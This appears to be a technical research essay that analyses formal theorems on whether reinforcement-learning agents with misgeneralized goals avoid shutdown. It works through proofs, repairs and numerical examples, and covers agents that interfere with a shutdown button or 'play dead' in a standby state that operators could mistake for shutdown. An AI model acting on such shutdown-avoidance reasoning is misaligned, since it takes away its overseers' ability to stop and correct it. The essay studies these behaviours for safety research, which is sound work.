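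Whether real training is retargetable depends on how well it explores. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, never reached the first key in published experiments. Because it never collects an item, it gets no reward under any weights, so permuting them can't change what it learns or make it leave the room. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword. If it stayed in the first room because keys had the higher weight, swapping the two weights would make it go for the sword. However, the paper's list of possible inventories includes one with both items, which is worth more than the key alone. A perfect optimizer would therefore leave the first room under any positive weights, and the swap changes the behaviour only of a learner that has not discovered this.

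*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* expects Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, to be more retargetable than DQN because it explores better. The paper speculates that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm must be able to train agents for many different tasks. For example, an agent that earns 1 point for being in the starting position will learn to stay there. If we move that point to the end of the game, only a training method that can reach the end will produce an agent that plays the game through. On this account, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 could not yet learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown, so they did not resist it, and greater capability would remove that protection. The paper relies on published results for two algorithms and reports no training runs with permuted weights,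 so its account of training is a hypothesis.

An appendix gives a more general criterion that we can apply without knowing how training works internally. Suppose the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller set. For each reward function under study and each of the n relabellings, we permute the rewards and train again. If the new agent is always at least as likely to reach the corresponding copy as the old agent was to reach the smaller set, the n-fold majority follows.

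For example, suppose training with a high weight on keys produces an agent that stays in the first room with the key 90% of the time. After we swap the weights of keys and swords, the criterion requires the new agent to fetch a sword at least 90% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the criterion fails, but the swap has still changed the likelier outcome, and a direct check of the theorem's three conditions might show that it applies. If the agent fetches a sword 30% of the time and otherwise stays in the room, staying in the room is still the likelier outcome. Researchers could measure these frequencies in a simulated environment for a sample of reward functions, but they could not test every one.

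### Designers' rewards and learned goals

Applying Turner and Tadepalli's method to CoinRun would mean moving the 10 points from the coin to something else and training another agent. Krakovna and Kramar leave the points on the coin and ask which goals fit the behaviour of the agent already trained.

The majorities therefore support different conclusions. Turner and Tadepalli count the rewards that designers might have chosen. They don't need to assume that the trained network has a goal, but the reward that designers actually use may not be in the majority. Krakovna and Kramar avoid this objection by counting only goals that are consistent with the training that took place, but they have to assume that the agent has learned one of these goals at random.

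They also need the agent to act on that goal outside training. They define f as an algorithm that produces an optimal policy "on the training data", but their proof applies f in a state the agent has never visited and treats its choice there as optimal too. They take this possibility seriously because of goal misgeneralization.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest a link between the two approaches, which they call speculative. A highly capable agent might pursue goals represented inside its network, and different reward functions might instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, redirecting training would also redirect the learned goal. Krakovna and Kramar's argument does not need this link because it never changes the training reward.

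Restricting goals to the training-compatible set makes condition 2 harder to meet. Most of Turner and Tadepalli's examples allow every reward vector, so a permuted vector is always in the set. But a permuted goal can easily fall outside the training-compatible set, as three of the six arrangements of 0, 1 and 2 do in the three-state world.

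## Why most compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown

To keep permuted goals inside the training-compatible set, Krakovna and Kramar permute only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training. Whether this always works depends on how completely the new situation is cut off from training, as explained below. They also need a choice that swapping these rewards can reverse. The choice of whether to shut down is one, because in their model the agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once, while it can return to some other states for as long as it keeps running.

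### The shutdown setting

The agent is in a state, s_new, that it never visited in training. One of its actions leads with certainty to a terminal state, s_term, which is also new. Every other action in s_new counts as avoiding shutdown. All rewards are zero or positive. Shutting down is worth γ times the reward of s_term, because the agent gets that reward one step later and no reward after it. The lack of any later reward is also an assumption, but it appears only in Krakovna and Kramar's introduction and in their formula for the value of shutdown, not in the list of assumptions at the end of their paper.

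Here, "avoiding shutdown" means only that the agent declines the shutdown action in s_new. It may still shut down ten steps later, after collecting something on the way. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) warn in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that, in their later model too, an agent that is sure to shut down eventually may resist for a while first. They also describe "playing dead", using an example where they replace the shutdown state with a near-copy in which the agent earns almost nothing but has a small probability of waking up. This hardly changes the environment, yet nearly optimal policies now never end in shutdown. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, entering such a standby state would count as avoiding shutdown.

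Nobody asks the agent to shut down, either. Shutdown is just an available action, one that most designers would want a working system not to take. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defines the practical problem as getting an agent to shut down when asked, in the circumstances that matter, and not to try to prevent the request. He also describes a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone presses it.

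The two models are easy to connect if the agent maximizes expected reward. When the button has probability p of being pressed, the agent's expected reward is p times the value of shutting down plus 1 − p times the value of carrying on. If carrying on is worth more, lowering p raises the expected reward, so the agent will interfere with the button when it can do so without losing reward elsewhere. This assumes that its goal assigns the same reward to an outcome whether or not someone has asked the agent to stop. A goal could instead assign a high reward to being off after a request and a low one otherwise, but the model would then need two shutdown states.

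### States the agent can return to

A state is recurrent if, under some policy, the agent returns to it with probability 1 every time it leaves. The simplest kind is a self-loop, where the agent can stay put. Every stop on a circular route is also recurrent. The shutdown state isn't recurrent, because the run ends there.

Krakovna and Kramar's first proposition is that if the agent can reach a recurrent state from s_new, a single policy will both take it there and keep bringing it back. The proof combines two policies, one that gets to the state and one that returns to it. The agent follows the returning policy in states where that policy is certain to reach the recurrent state, and the other policy everywhere else. Once the agent arrives, it stays in those states with probability 1, so it never switches back to the other policy.

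The next step is to measure how much a reward in that state would be worth. The discounted visit count, V, is

V is the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over the steps t = 1, 2, 3, … at which the agent is in the state.

A visit on the first step after s_new counts as 1, a visit on the second as γ, and so on. If the agent visits the state on steps 1, 4, 7 and every third step after that, V is 1/(1 − γ³), which is about 3.7 when γ = 0.9 and about 34 when γ = 0.99.

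The second proposition is that V grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A policy that always returns to the state visits it infinitely often. V is at least 1,000, for example, if γ is so close to 1 that discounting removes less than half the total of the first 2,000 visits. When the timing of the visits is random, the paper uses the monotone convergence theorem to show the same for the average. So every recurrent state has a threshold below 1 above which any γ makes V exceed 1, and a given reward is then worth more in that state than in s_term.

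### Why one swap is enough

Let x be the reward of s_term and y the reward of a recurrent state with V greater than 1. Shutting down is worth γx. Going to the recurrent state and returning to it is worth at least γyV, and more if the agent collects other rewards on the way. The published proof states this as an equality, but the lower bound is enough, and it holds because rewards are nonnegative.

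The third proposition, the main step in the argument, is that if shutdown is optimal, swapping the two rewards makes it no longer optimal. For shutdown to be optimal, x must be at least yV, which makes x larger than y. After the swap, shutting down is worth only γy, while returning to the recurrent state is worth at least γxV, which is more than γx and therefore more than γy.

The swap turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, but many goals that favour carrying on still do so after the swap. For example, if V is 10, x is 1 and y is 2, the agent carries on before the swap because 1 is less than 20, and after it because 2 is less than 10.

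Let n be the number of recurrent states that the agent can reach from s_new and whose visit count exceeds 1. Krakovna and Kramar's main theorem uses n swaps, one between s_term and each of these states, and checks them against the three conditions for an n-fold majority. First, each swap turns the agent away from shutdown, by the third proposition. Second, the swaps affect only states outside training, which Krakovna and Kramar take to mean that the new goal is still compatible with training. Third, different swaps always produce different goals. Under a goal that favours shutdown, s_term has a higher reward than any of the n states. After a swap, exactly one of those states has that higher reward, so the new goal shows which swap produced it.

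The majority theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* implies that at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour continuing as favour shutdown, where n is the number of suitable recurrent states. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is at least half of the goals when n is 1, three quarters when n is 3, and 99% when n is 99.

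### Two gaps in the proof, and how to close them

Neither of these gaps invalidates the conclusion. The gaps and their repairs come from a line-by-line check of the proof, not from a published critique.

First, Krakovna and Kramar's proof of their first proposition assumes a policy that is certain to reach the recurrent state from s_new, but the proposition requires only that the state be "reachable", a word they do not define. Turner and colleagues call a state reachable if the agent has some positive probability of reaching it. Under that definition, the proposition can be false. For example, if carrying on leads to a self-loop with probability 5% and otherwise ends the run, no policy is certain to reach the self-loop.

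We can drop the requirement that the agent reaches the state with certainty if we accept a higher threshold for γ, because the rest of the argument only requires a visit count V above 1. With a 5% chance of arriving on the first step, V is 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 when γ = 0.9 and 5 when γ = 0.99, so the self-loop counts towards n once γ is above 0.95. The same combination of two policies works if the first policy reaches the state with positive probability, and V still grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

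The second gap is in the third proposition, which claims that yV is greater than y whenever V is greater than 1. The two are equal if y is zero. This is usually harmless, because x is still larger than y if x is positive. But if x is also zero, shutdown can be optimal only if nothing the agent could reach by carrying on has any reward. This is the tie-breaking problem described earlier, since no swap will make an agent that shuts down by default carry on instead. We can fix this by excluding goals that give zero reward to everything reachable from s_new, or by assuming that the agent does not break ties in favour of shutdown.

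### Three places to stay

Krakovna and Kramar give no numerical example, so suppose that from s_new the agent can shut down or move to one of three states, A, B and C, and stay there. With γ = 0.9, A, B and C each have a visit count of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A reward of 1 is worth 0.9 in the shutdown state and 9 in A, B or C. The agent shuts down only if the shutdown reward is at least ten times the highest reward among A, B and C. Since n is 3, at most a quarter of each orbit favours shutdown, by the theorem.

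With the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, the agent shuts down only when s_term gets the 1. This happens in one of the four arrangements, exactly a quarter, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

With the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 10, the agent avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements. Even if s_term gets the 10, the agent can earn 20 by visiting the state worth 2 ten times. If we raise the 10 to 21, the agent shuts down in the six arrangements that give s_term the highest reward, which is again a quarter of the orbit. For any four different positive rewards, leaving out exact ties, the agent shuts down in a quarter of the orbit if the highest reward is more than ten times the second highest, and in none of it otherwise.

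If we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, such lopsided goals are rare. For a shutdown reward of x, the other three must all be below x/10, which has probability (x/10)³. Averaging over x gives 1/4,000. With n other states that each have visit count V, the same calculation gives 1/((n + 1)Vⁿ), so raising γ to 0.99 reduces the probability for three states to 1/4,000,000.

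The guarantee of three quarters is nearly exact when most goals reward only a single state, but very loose when they reward every state a little. For example, suppose each state has reward 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. Most goals drawn this way are zero everywhere, but among those that reward anything, about 24.6% favour shutdown, just under the 25% that the guarantee allows. The theorem doesn't determine which kind of goal a trained agent would have.

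### Distance and discounting

A self-loop k steps away from s_new has a visit count of γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). It counts towards n if that is more than 1.

| Discount factor γ | Visit count one step away | Farthest self-loop that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 steps |

At γ = 0.5, a self-loop two steps away has a visit count of exactly 1, which is too low to count toward n. At γ = 0.9, a self-loop 22 steps away has a count of about 1.09, which is just high enough. It adds as much to n as a self-loop one step away, although the agent's preference for it is much weaker. If all three self-loops are 22 steps away and no state on the way gives reward, independent uniform rewards lead to shutdown about 19% of the time, compared with 0.025% when all three are one step away, even though the guarantee is three quarters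 in both cases.

The prediction can reverse for an agent that discounts steeply. If the three self-loops are five steps away, γ is 0.5, and every state on the way has zero reward, the visit count is 1/8. The agent then continues only if a self-loop's reward is more than eight times that of shutdown. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four end states, it shuts down in all 24 arrangements. Gunter and colleagues mention steep discounting as one way a flawed objective could still encourage an agent to shut down.

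States on a ring also count separately, and their visit counts depend on the ring's length. Suppose an agent that avoids shutdown can only go round a ring of ten states. The state it reaches at step k has a visit count of γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ¹⁰). Only the first five states count when γ = 0.9, but all ten count when γ = 0.93.

Requiring a high γ is therefore a real restriction on the agent as well as the environment. Krakovna and Kramar include γ in the Markov decision process, so the training reward and the learned goal share it. Designers choose a discount factor for their training algorithm, but the agent's actions in a new situation depend on how much weight it has learned to give to later outcomes, and the proof doesn't link the two. What a given γ means in time also depends on how long a step lasts. At 0.99 per step, an agent gives half weight to rewards about 69 steps away, which may be a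 few seconds in a video game or more than two months if each step is a day's work.

### Where the zero is

The result depends on the assumption that rewards are nonnegative. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the goal 0, 0, 0, 1 gives −2, −2, −2, −1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Shutting down immediately now gives the agent a return of −0.9 or −1.8, while carrying on gives at most −9 because the agent receives a negative reward at every step. The agent therefore shuts down in all four arrangements.

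Subtracting a constant from every reward makes carrying on less attractive relative to shutting down, because carrying on has more steps. Subtracting 1 lowers the value of staying in A, B or C by 9 and the value of shutting down by 0.9. In the three arrangements where the agent carried on, it shuts down instead if we subtract more than 10/9, or about 1.11. Adding a constant has the opposite effect. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the agent doesn't shut down in any arrangement.

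Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same reversal for a more abstract agent. They study idealized learners that choose actions and receive observations and rewards, and they define death as the environment no longer sending the agent anything. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering an inescapable state where the reward is always 0. If the agent has the true model of its environment and rewards are never negative, it avoids certain death whenever some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 changes death from the worst outcome to the best, because the reward for being dead stays at 0.

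Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown state works in almost the same way. It gives a reward once and then, in effect, gives 0 forever. Subtracting 2 lowers that one reward but doesn't change the zeros after it.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety mechanism, since an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that this agent would be dangerous in its own way. Gunter and colleagues object that it would also be little use, because it would shut down instead of working.

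If training has no endings, it can't show whether a learned goal's rewards are above or below zero. Adding the same constant to every reward then changes the value of all policies equally, so a goal and its shifted copy lead to the same actions in every training state. The two goals lead to different actions only when the agent first has the option of stopping. If training episodes do end, behaviour gives some information, though it may not be enough. For example, an agent that has learned to run straight to a coin, where the level ends, might have a goal with a reward of 10 for the coin or one with a reward of -1 for every step before the end. In front of a shutdown switch, the agent would run on to the coin under the first goal, but under the second it would use the switch if that were quicker. The second goal is plausible because designers often penalise each step to make an agent hurry,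 but Krakovna and Kramar's assumption excludes it.

The conclusion still holds under a weaker assumption if the agent has enough places to choose from. If the rewards in the three-state example are uniform between −1 and 1, the agent shuts down in about 12.6% of draws. As γ approaches 1, this falls only to 1/8, the probability that all three places to stay have negative rewards. More places make shutdown less likely because the agent needs only one attractive place to stay. With ten places, the probability that all have negative rewards is about one in a thousand. If every reward is negative, adding places reduces shutdown much less. With three places and rewards between −1 and 0, the agent shuts down in about 86% of draws.

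### If the shutdown state keeps paying

Turner and colleagues use a different convention, in which a terminal state leads back to itself and the agent keeps collecting that state's reward at every step. Shutdown in the three-state example then has a visit count of 10, like the other states, so the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. The table gives the share of arrangements or random draws that lead to shutdown, with γ at 0.9.

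| Rewards | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | none | 1 in 4 |
| −2, −2, −2, −1 | all | 1 in 4 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| Uniform from −1 to 0 | about 6 in 7 | 1 in 4 |

In the right-hand column, moving the zero point of the rewards makes no difference because every course of action now lasts equally long, so this example no longer needs the assumption of nonnegative rewards. The extreme figures also disappear, and the share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is always the three quarters that the theorem guarantees.

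But Krakovna and Kramar's proof does not apply here, because it needs a recurrent state with a higher visit count than the shutdown state, whose count of 1/(1 − γ) is already the maximum. For states next to s_new, a symmetry argument works instead. For more distant states, swapping rewards may fail to make shutdown worse. Suppose γ is 0.9, s_term has a reward of 1, and a self-loop two steps away has a reward of 0.95. Shutdown is better, and it is still better after the swap, since 0.95 is more than 0.9 × 1. For any one orbit of different rewards, the swaps work if γ is close enough to 1, but no single γ below 1 works for all orbits. This is why Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for agents that maximize long-run average reward, where delays don't matter.

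The reason most goals favour avoiding shutdown also differs between the two conventions. In the earlier ring of ten states, suppose the agent can either shut down or go round for ever. One of the eleven states has a reward of 0, the rest have a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. If the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, it carries on in all eleven arrangements, because going round yields a total of at least about 90 and shutdown yields at most 1. If it receives the shutdown reward at every step, it shuts down in ten of the eleven, because a steady 1 is better than a ring with a 0 in it. The ring offers no choices after the first step, but Krakovna and Kramar's theorem still counts it as ten recurrent states and guarantees that the agent carries on in at least ten elevenths of the orbit. In their model, then, an agent can avoid shutdown merely because running for longer brings more rewards,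 whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it does so because it has more places to end up, which is closer to the idea that power consists in having options.

Which convention suits a real shutdown depends on the goal. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is for parcels to reach their addresses. A delivered parcel stays delivered after someone switches the robot off, so the world can still be better or worse by the goal's standards, and the shutdown state should keep giving reward. If the goal is instead for the robot itself to be driving, or to be receiving a reward signal, nothing of value happens once it is off, so a state that gives reward once and then stops is a good approximation.

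Krakovna and Kramar define goals as outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, which fits the parcels better than the driving. For goals about the world, a shutdown state that keeps giving reward is the better model, and its predictions do not depend on where we set zero on the reward scale. However, an agent trained in episodes collects nothing after an episode ends, so it may have learned to treat every ending as the end of all reward. For such an agent, their convention would be right.

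That choice makes it harder to treat shutdown as one state, because a robot switched off with an empty van leaves a different world from one switched off with a full van. Turner and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of Pac-Man, where the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game. Pac-Man can reach thousands of final configurations by surviving, but only one by dying at once. An agent with a goal about parcels might likewise refuse to shut down now but accept it after the last delivery.

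### Finite states

The proof assumes a finite number of states, partly because it relies on counting. With infinitely many states, an orbit can be infinite too, and "n times as many" loses its ordinary meaning. Finiteness also makes it easy to find recurrent states, because an agent that runs forever in a finite world must keep returning to some states, while in an infinite world it may never return to any.

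This matters for agents with memory. Gunter and colleagues point out that a Markov decision process describes an agent with a fixed policy, and suggest modeling one that learns or changes by treating the contents of its memory as part of the state. This is a sensible extension, but it can remove the recurrent states. An agent that keeps a growing record of what it has done is never in exactly the same state twice, even if it never leaves the same room, so n is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent may still have reason to avoid shutdown, for example if every new state gives it a reward of 1.

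A very large finite world is only a little better. Suppose the state includes a clock, and carrying on means cycling through 1,000 clock readings. At γ = 0.99, only the first reading has a visit count above 1, so n is 1 and the guarantee is a half. Yet if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, going round the cycle is worth on average about 50 times the highest possible reward for shutting down. We could improve the guarantee by grouping states that differ only in the time or in some irrelevant memory, but we would have to assume that the agent's goal doesn't depend on those differences either. That assumption fails if each state has its own independent reward.

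The model also assumes that the agent knows what its actions do, since otherwise it couldn't act optimally in a state it has never seen. But shutdown is hard to learn about. Martin and colleagues show that as AIXI, an idealized agent that learns about its environment by acting in it, survives longer, its estimate of the risk of death falls towards zero on the path it follows. This happens even if the danger is real, because AIXI never observes the event that would prove it wrong. Agents trained over many episodes can learn about shutdown more easily, because training can adjust them after a run has ended badly. But if an agent's training contained no shutdown at all, it would have to infer from other experience what the shutdown action does. If it didn't expect that action to switch it off, it would have no reason to avoid it.

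## How far deployment must differ from training

A swap in the shutdown proof counts only if the resulting goal is still consistent with training. Krakovna and Kramar ensure this by assuming that once the agent is in s_new, it can never reach a state it visited in training. They call this a significant distributional shift and say that it occurs in CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right in training and doesn't move during a level, so an agent that starts a level with the coin in the middle never enters a training state.

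Every state the agent can reach from s_new is then unvisited. Krakovna and Kramar justify the swaps by the general principle that any permutation that leaves the rewards of visited states unchanged turns one compatible goal into another. This principle is false, but we can repair the proof. The counterexamples and the repair below come from checking the proof, not from a published critique.

### Rewards the agent turned down

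In the three-state world, the agent went left to L, with reward 1, rather than right to R, with reward 0. Now we add a remote state with reward 5. The agent has visited neither R nor the remote state, so we can swap their rewards under the principle, which gives R a reward of 5. With γ at 0.9, going left is still worth 9, but going right is now worth 45. An agent with the new goal would have gone right in training, so that goal does not fit the agent's training behavior.

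The theorem does not use this particular swap, because it only exchanges the reward of s_term with that of a state reachable from s_new. But the same problem can arise with that exchange, because the assumption rules out reaching training states from s_new but not reaching s_new from training states.

Suppose an agent can stay in a state L or leave it, and always stays during training. Leaving takes it to s_new, where it can shut down or move to a state A and remain there. It cannot return to L, so the assumption holds.

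Suppose the rewards 0, 1, 100 and 500 are assigned to the four states. Ten of the 24 arrangements make staying in L optimal. Of these ten goals, four favour carrying on and six favour shutdown, but the theorem implies that at least as many should favour carrying on as shutdown, because there is one suitable recurrent state, A. For example, if L has 100 and s_term has 500, staying is worth 900 and leaving to shut down is worth only about 405, so this goal is one of the ten. If we swap the rewards of A and s_term, leaving becomes worth about 4,050, and staying is no longer optimal.

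The agent's choice to stay in L rules out goals that make A much better than L. Those goals would have led the agent to carry on, so ruling them out raises the share of goals for which shutdown is optimal in s_new. If we draw each reward uniformly between 0 and 1, the increase is modest, from 5% of all goals to about 8.9% of the goals that fit the training. Most goals that fit the training still lead the agent to carry on, but the published proof does not establish this.

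### Starting in a separate place

The step works if the agent could not have reached the swapped states from any training state. The value of a course of action in training depends only on rewards the agent could reach. Swapping rewards it could not reach changes none of these values, so the actions that were optimal in training stay optimal.

Deployment therefore has to begin in a state that the agent could not have reached during training, like a new level of a game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a formal model with this structure. A level determines where the agent starts and how the environment responds to its actions, and no action changes the level. If we count each combination of a level and a position in it as a separate state, the agent can't move between training levels and deployment levels.

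The repaired condition excludes some natural cases. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a laboratory with an open door and never goes out. If it later finds itself in the corridor, the theorem does not apply, because the robot could have gone there during training and preferred not to. The theorem can apply if the door was locked throughout training and the robot could not open it, because the corridor was then out of reach.

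The condition is also easier to meet than the phrase "significant distributional shift" suggests. A new CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place shares no complete state with the training levels, so it meets the condition just as well as a level with the coin moved, even though it is much more like the training levels. The condition depends on which states the agent can reach and doesn't measure how much they differ from those in training.

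In Krakovna and Kramar's model, unvisited states can have any rewards, however closely they resemble visited ones. The model in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is more restrictive. Its rewards depend on states and actions but not on the level, so a goal can't value an event in one level and ignore the same event in another unless the state differs.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that capable systems misgeneralize less as they encounter a broader range of environments. Broader training has no such effect if the rewards in each new level can vary independently of those in other levels, because training on a thousand more levels would still not constrain the rewards in the next one. The CoinRun experiments support Thorstad, since moving the coin in 2% of training levels improved behaviour in levels the agent had never seen. His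 own evidence is weaker. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests they open, it explained why that would be a mistake. The model can therefore describe the intended goal, but an agent may still pursue a different one.

### Agents that have shut down before

The agent must also never have visited the shutdown state, s_term, in training. If it has, its training behaviour constrains the reward of s_term, and the swaps can produce a reward function that no longer fits that behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that practised shutting down, which is an obvious thing for a developer to try.

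The proof can still cover an agent that could have shut down in training but never did, provided that its usual behaviour kept it among visited states and that it could not reach the counted recurrent states in training. Each swap lowers the reward of s_term, so shutting down becomes even less attractive to an agent that already declined to do it.

Under the random-draw assumption, we can calculate how practice at shutting down in training affects shutdown in deployment. Suppose that in each of m training situations the agent could shut down or stay in a different state, and it shut down every time. In deployment it can shut down or settle in one of three new states. All rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and s_term is the same state throughout. The table gives the share of compatible goals that lead the agent to shut down in deployment, under the two conventions for the shutdown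 reward discussed above.

| Shutdowns in training (m) | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.079% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.097% | 97% |

If the agent keeps receiving reward after shutdown, practicing shutdown in training works well. Each shutdown in training is evidence that s_term has a high reward, so after a hundred of them, few new states are likely to have a higher one. If the agent receives the reward only once, even the highest possible reward is equivalent to at most a tenth of that amount per step in a state where the agent can stay. The share then cannot exceed 0.1%, however often the agent has shut down before.

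Both columns depend on treating "off" as one state. If being off in one level is a different state from being off in the next, training doesn't constrain the reward of the new shutdown state, so practice has no effect and the shares stay at 0.025% and 25%. The repaired theorem would then apply even to an agent that had shut down in every training level, and would still imply that most compatible goals lead it to carry on in the next one. Whether the theorem covers such an agent depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

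### If the agent can go back

Krakovna and Kramar would like to see relaxed their assumption that the agent cannot reach training states from s_new. We can drop it if the agent could not have reached the new recurrent states from training. The swaps between s_term and those new states still work, but we have to leave the training states out of the count n because their rewards must stay fixed.

Familiar states can also give the agent reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose that from s_new it can only shut down or go back to L, which it chose over R in training. There are no new recurrent states, so n is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. But the agent's earlier choice suggests L has a fairly high reward. With uniformly distributed rewards and a shutdown state that gives reward only once, 5% of goals favour shutdown if we ignore training and 0.33% if we take it into account. If shutdown keeps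 giving reward, the share falls from 50% to 33%. An agent like this avoids shutdown to return to what it was doing in training, which may be the work its designers wanted.

If training has fixed the reward of L exactly, we can directly compare shutting down with going back to L. If the reward of L is 1, a one-time reward for shutdown must be at least 10 to be worth taking, but if it is 0, being able to return to L gives the agent no reason to continue.

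Cases are still difficult when the agent can move back and forth between familiar and unfamiliar places, as it can in most of the physical world. Its behaviour in training then depends partly on the rewards it expects in unfamiliar places, and permuting those rewards may make them inconsistent with that behaviour.

### Measuring a small change

Gunter and colleagues start from the other end. If an agent is known to shut down in one environment, will it also do so in a similar one? They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares states by the rewards and transitions that follow from them. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same rewards and if each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. The metric extends this to states that match only approximately:

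distance = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the probabilities of the next states).

The weights c_R and c_T are positive and sum to 1, and c_T is at least γ. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the smallest total we can get when moving probability between states to turn one set into the other, where each move adds the amount moved times the distance between the two states. The definition is circular, but it still has a solution because c_T is below 1. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which uses the metric for language-model agents, notes that states close under this metric lead to similar rewards and futures even if they look completely different.

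For example, let c_T be 0.9 and c_R be 0.1. If two states differ in reward by 0.1 and lead to the same next state, the distance between them is 0.01. If the agent instead stays forever in whichever state it starts in, the reward difference recurs at every step and the distance is 0.1.

Gunter and colleagues compare two environments by matching each state in either one with the nearest state in the other. The distance between the environments is the largest distance between any two matched states.

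### Nearly optimal agents

The first theorem concerns agents that nearly maximize a known reward function. An environment is safe with stopping time N and tolerance ε if every policy that falls less than ε short of the best achievable value, from any state, reaches shutdown within N steps on average.

Suppose an agent can either finish its task, which earns 1 and ends the run, or wait a step for no reward. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent waits with probability q at each step, its expected return falls 0.1q/(1 − 0.9q) short of the best value. A tolerance of 0.05 allows q to be up to about 0.34, so the run lasts at most about 1.5 steps on average. A tolerance of 0.5 allows q to be up to about 0.91, and the average can reach 11 steps.

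According to the theorem, if an environment is safe with N and ε, any sufficiently similar environment is safe with N + 1 and ε/2, provided that none of its other states is too close to a shutdown state. For example, if the original environment is safe with N = 2 and ε = 0.05, an agent in the similar environment reaches shutdown within 3 steps on average if its value is less than 0.025 below the best possible there.

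The proof takes a policy from the new environment and runs its counterpart in the old one. Because values differ slightly between the environments, a policy within ε/2 of the best in the new one may be further from the best in the old one, but it stays within ε, so the old guarantee still applies. The transition probabilities also differ slightly, which can lengthen the average run, and N + 1 allows for that. Requiring the environments to be more alike can make both changes smaller.

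The main practical weakness is how similar the two environments must be. The distance between them has to be less than half the smallest distance between any two states of the original environment that are not bisimilar, so a single pair of almost bisimilar states makes the permitted distance tiny. Calculating the metric also takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the amount grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the size of both environments multiplies it by more than 32. Some poor solutions also meet the definition of safety. If every action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching the agent off, the environment is safe with a stopping time of 1,000, whatever the agent does before it is switched off.

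### Why a known reward is not enough

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not avoid goal misgeneralization, since both the metric and the test of near-optimality use a reward function that the analyst has to supply.

Suppose the agent in the waiting example trained in a grey waiting room, and someone then paints the room blue. The intended reward for waiting is 0 whether the room is grey or blue. The two rooms are bisimilar, so the distance between the environments is zero. Every policy that is nearly optimal for the intended reward finishes the task promptly.

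But the agent may have learned a goal that gives 0.5 per step for being in a blue room. This goal fits the training, where no room was blue. In the blue room, waiting forever is worth about 5 and finishing is worth 1, so the agent never finishes. If we calculated the metric with the learned goal, the two rooms would be far apart and the theorem would not apply, but we would have to know the goal to do this.

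The theorem can still be useful for an agent whose objective is known but badly chosen. It requires only that pursuing the objective leads to shutdown, whether or not the objective reflects what people want.

### Playing dead

The condition that no other state be too close to shutdown excludes the earlier "playing dead" example, where a standby state replaces shutdown. In standby, the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward δ and wakes it with probability δ. With γ at 0.9 and δ at 0.001, standby is less than 0.01 away from real shutdown, yet the agent wakes after 1,000 steps on average, and the run never ends.

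Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments, and say the example can be described as deceptive behaviour. That description goes further than the mathematics supports. In their construction, no policy can reach real shutdown any more, because every route now leads to standby. The agent does choose to wake up, but it avoids shutdown because the off switch is faulty.

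The agent's preference matters more if both real shutdown and standby are available. Suppose real shutdown is worth 0 and waking up from standby leads to a state worth 10. Standby is then worth about 0.1. An exactly optimal agent chooses standby, but an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.2 could choose either.

An operator could easily mistake one state for the other. If the agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking at each step, the operator would have to watch for about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing it wake. If the chance were one in a million, it would take about 3 million steps.

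Nobody seems to have directly extended these stability theorems or the 2023 shutdown theorem by October 2026, but researchers have worked on related problems. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether an observer who doesn't know an environment's transition probabilities can verify from samples that a fixed policy will reach a target with probability 1. The target could be shutdown.

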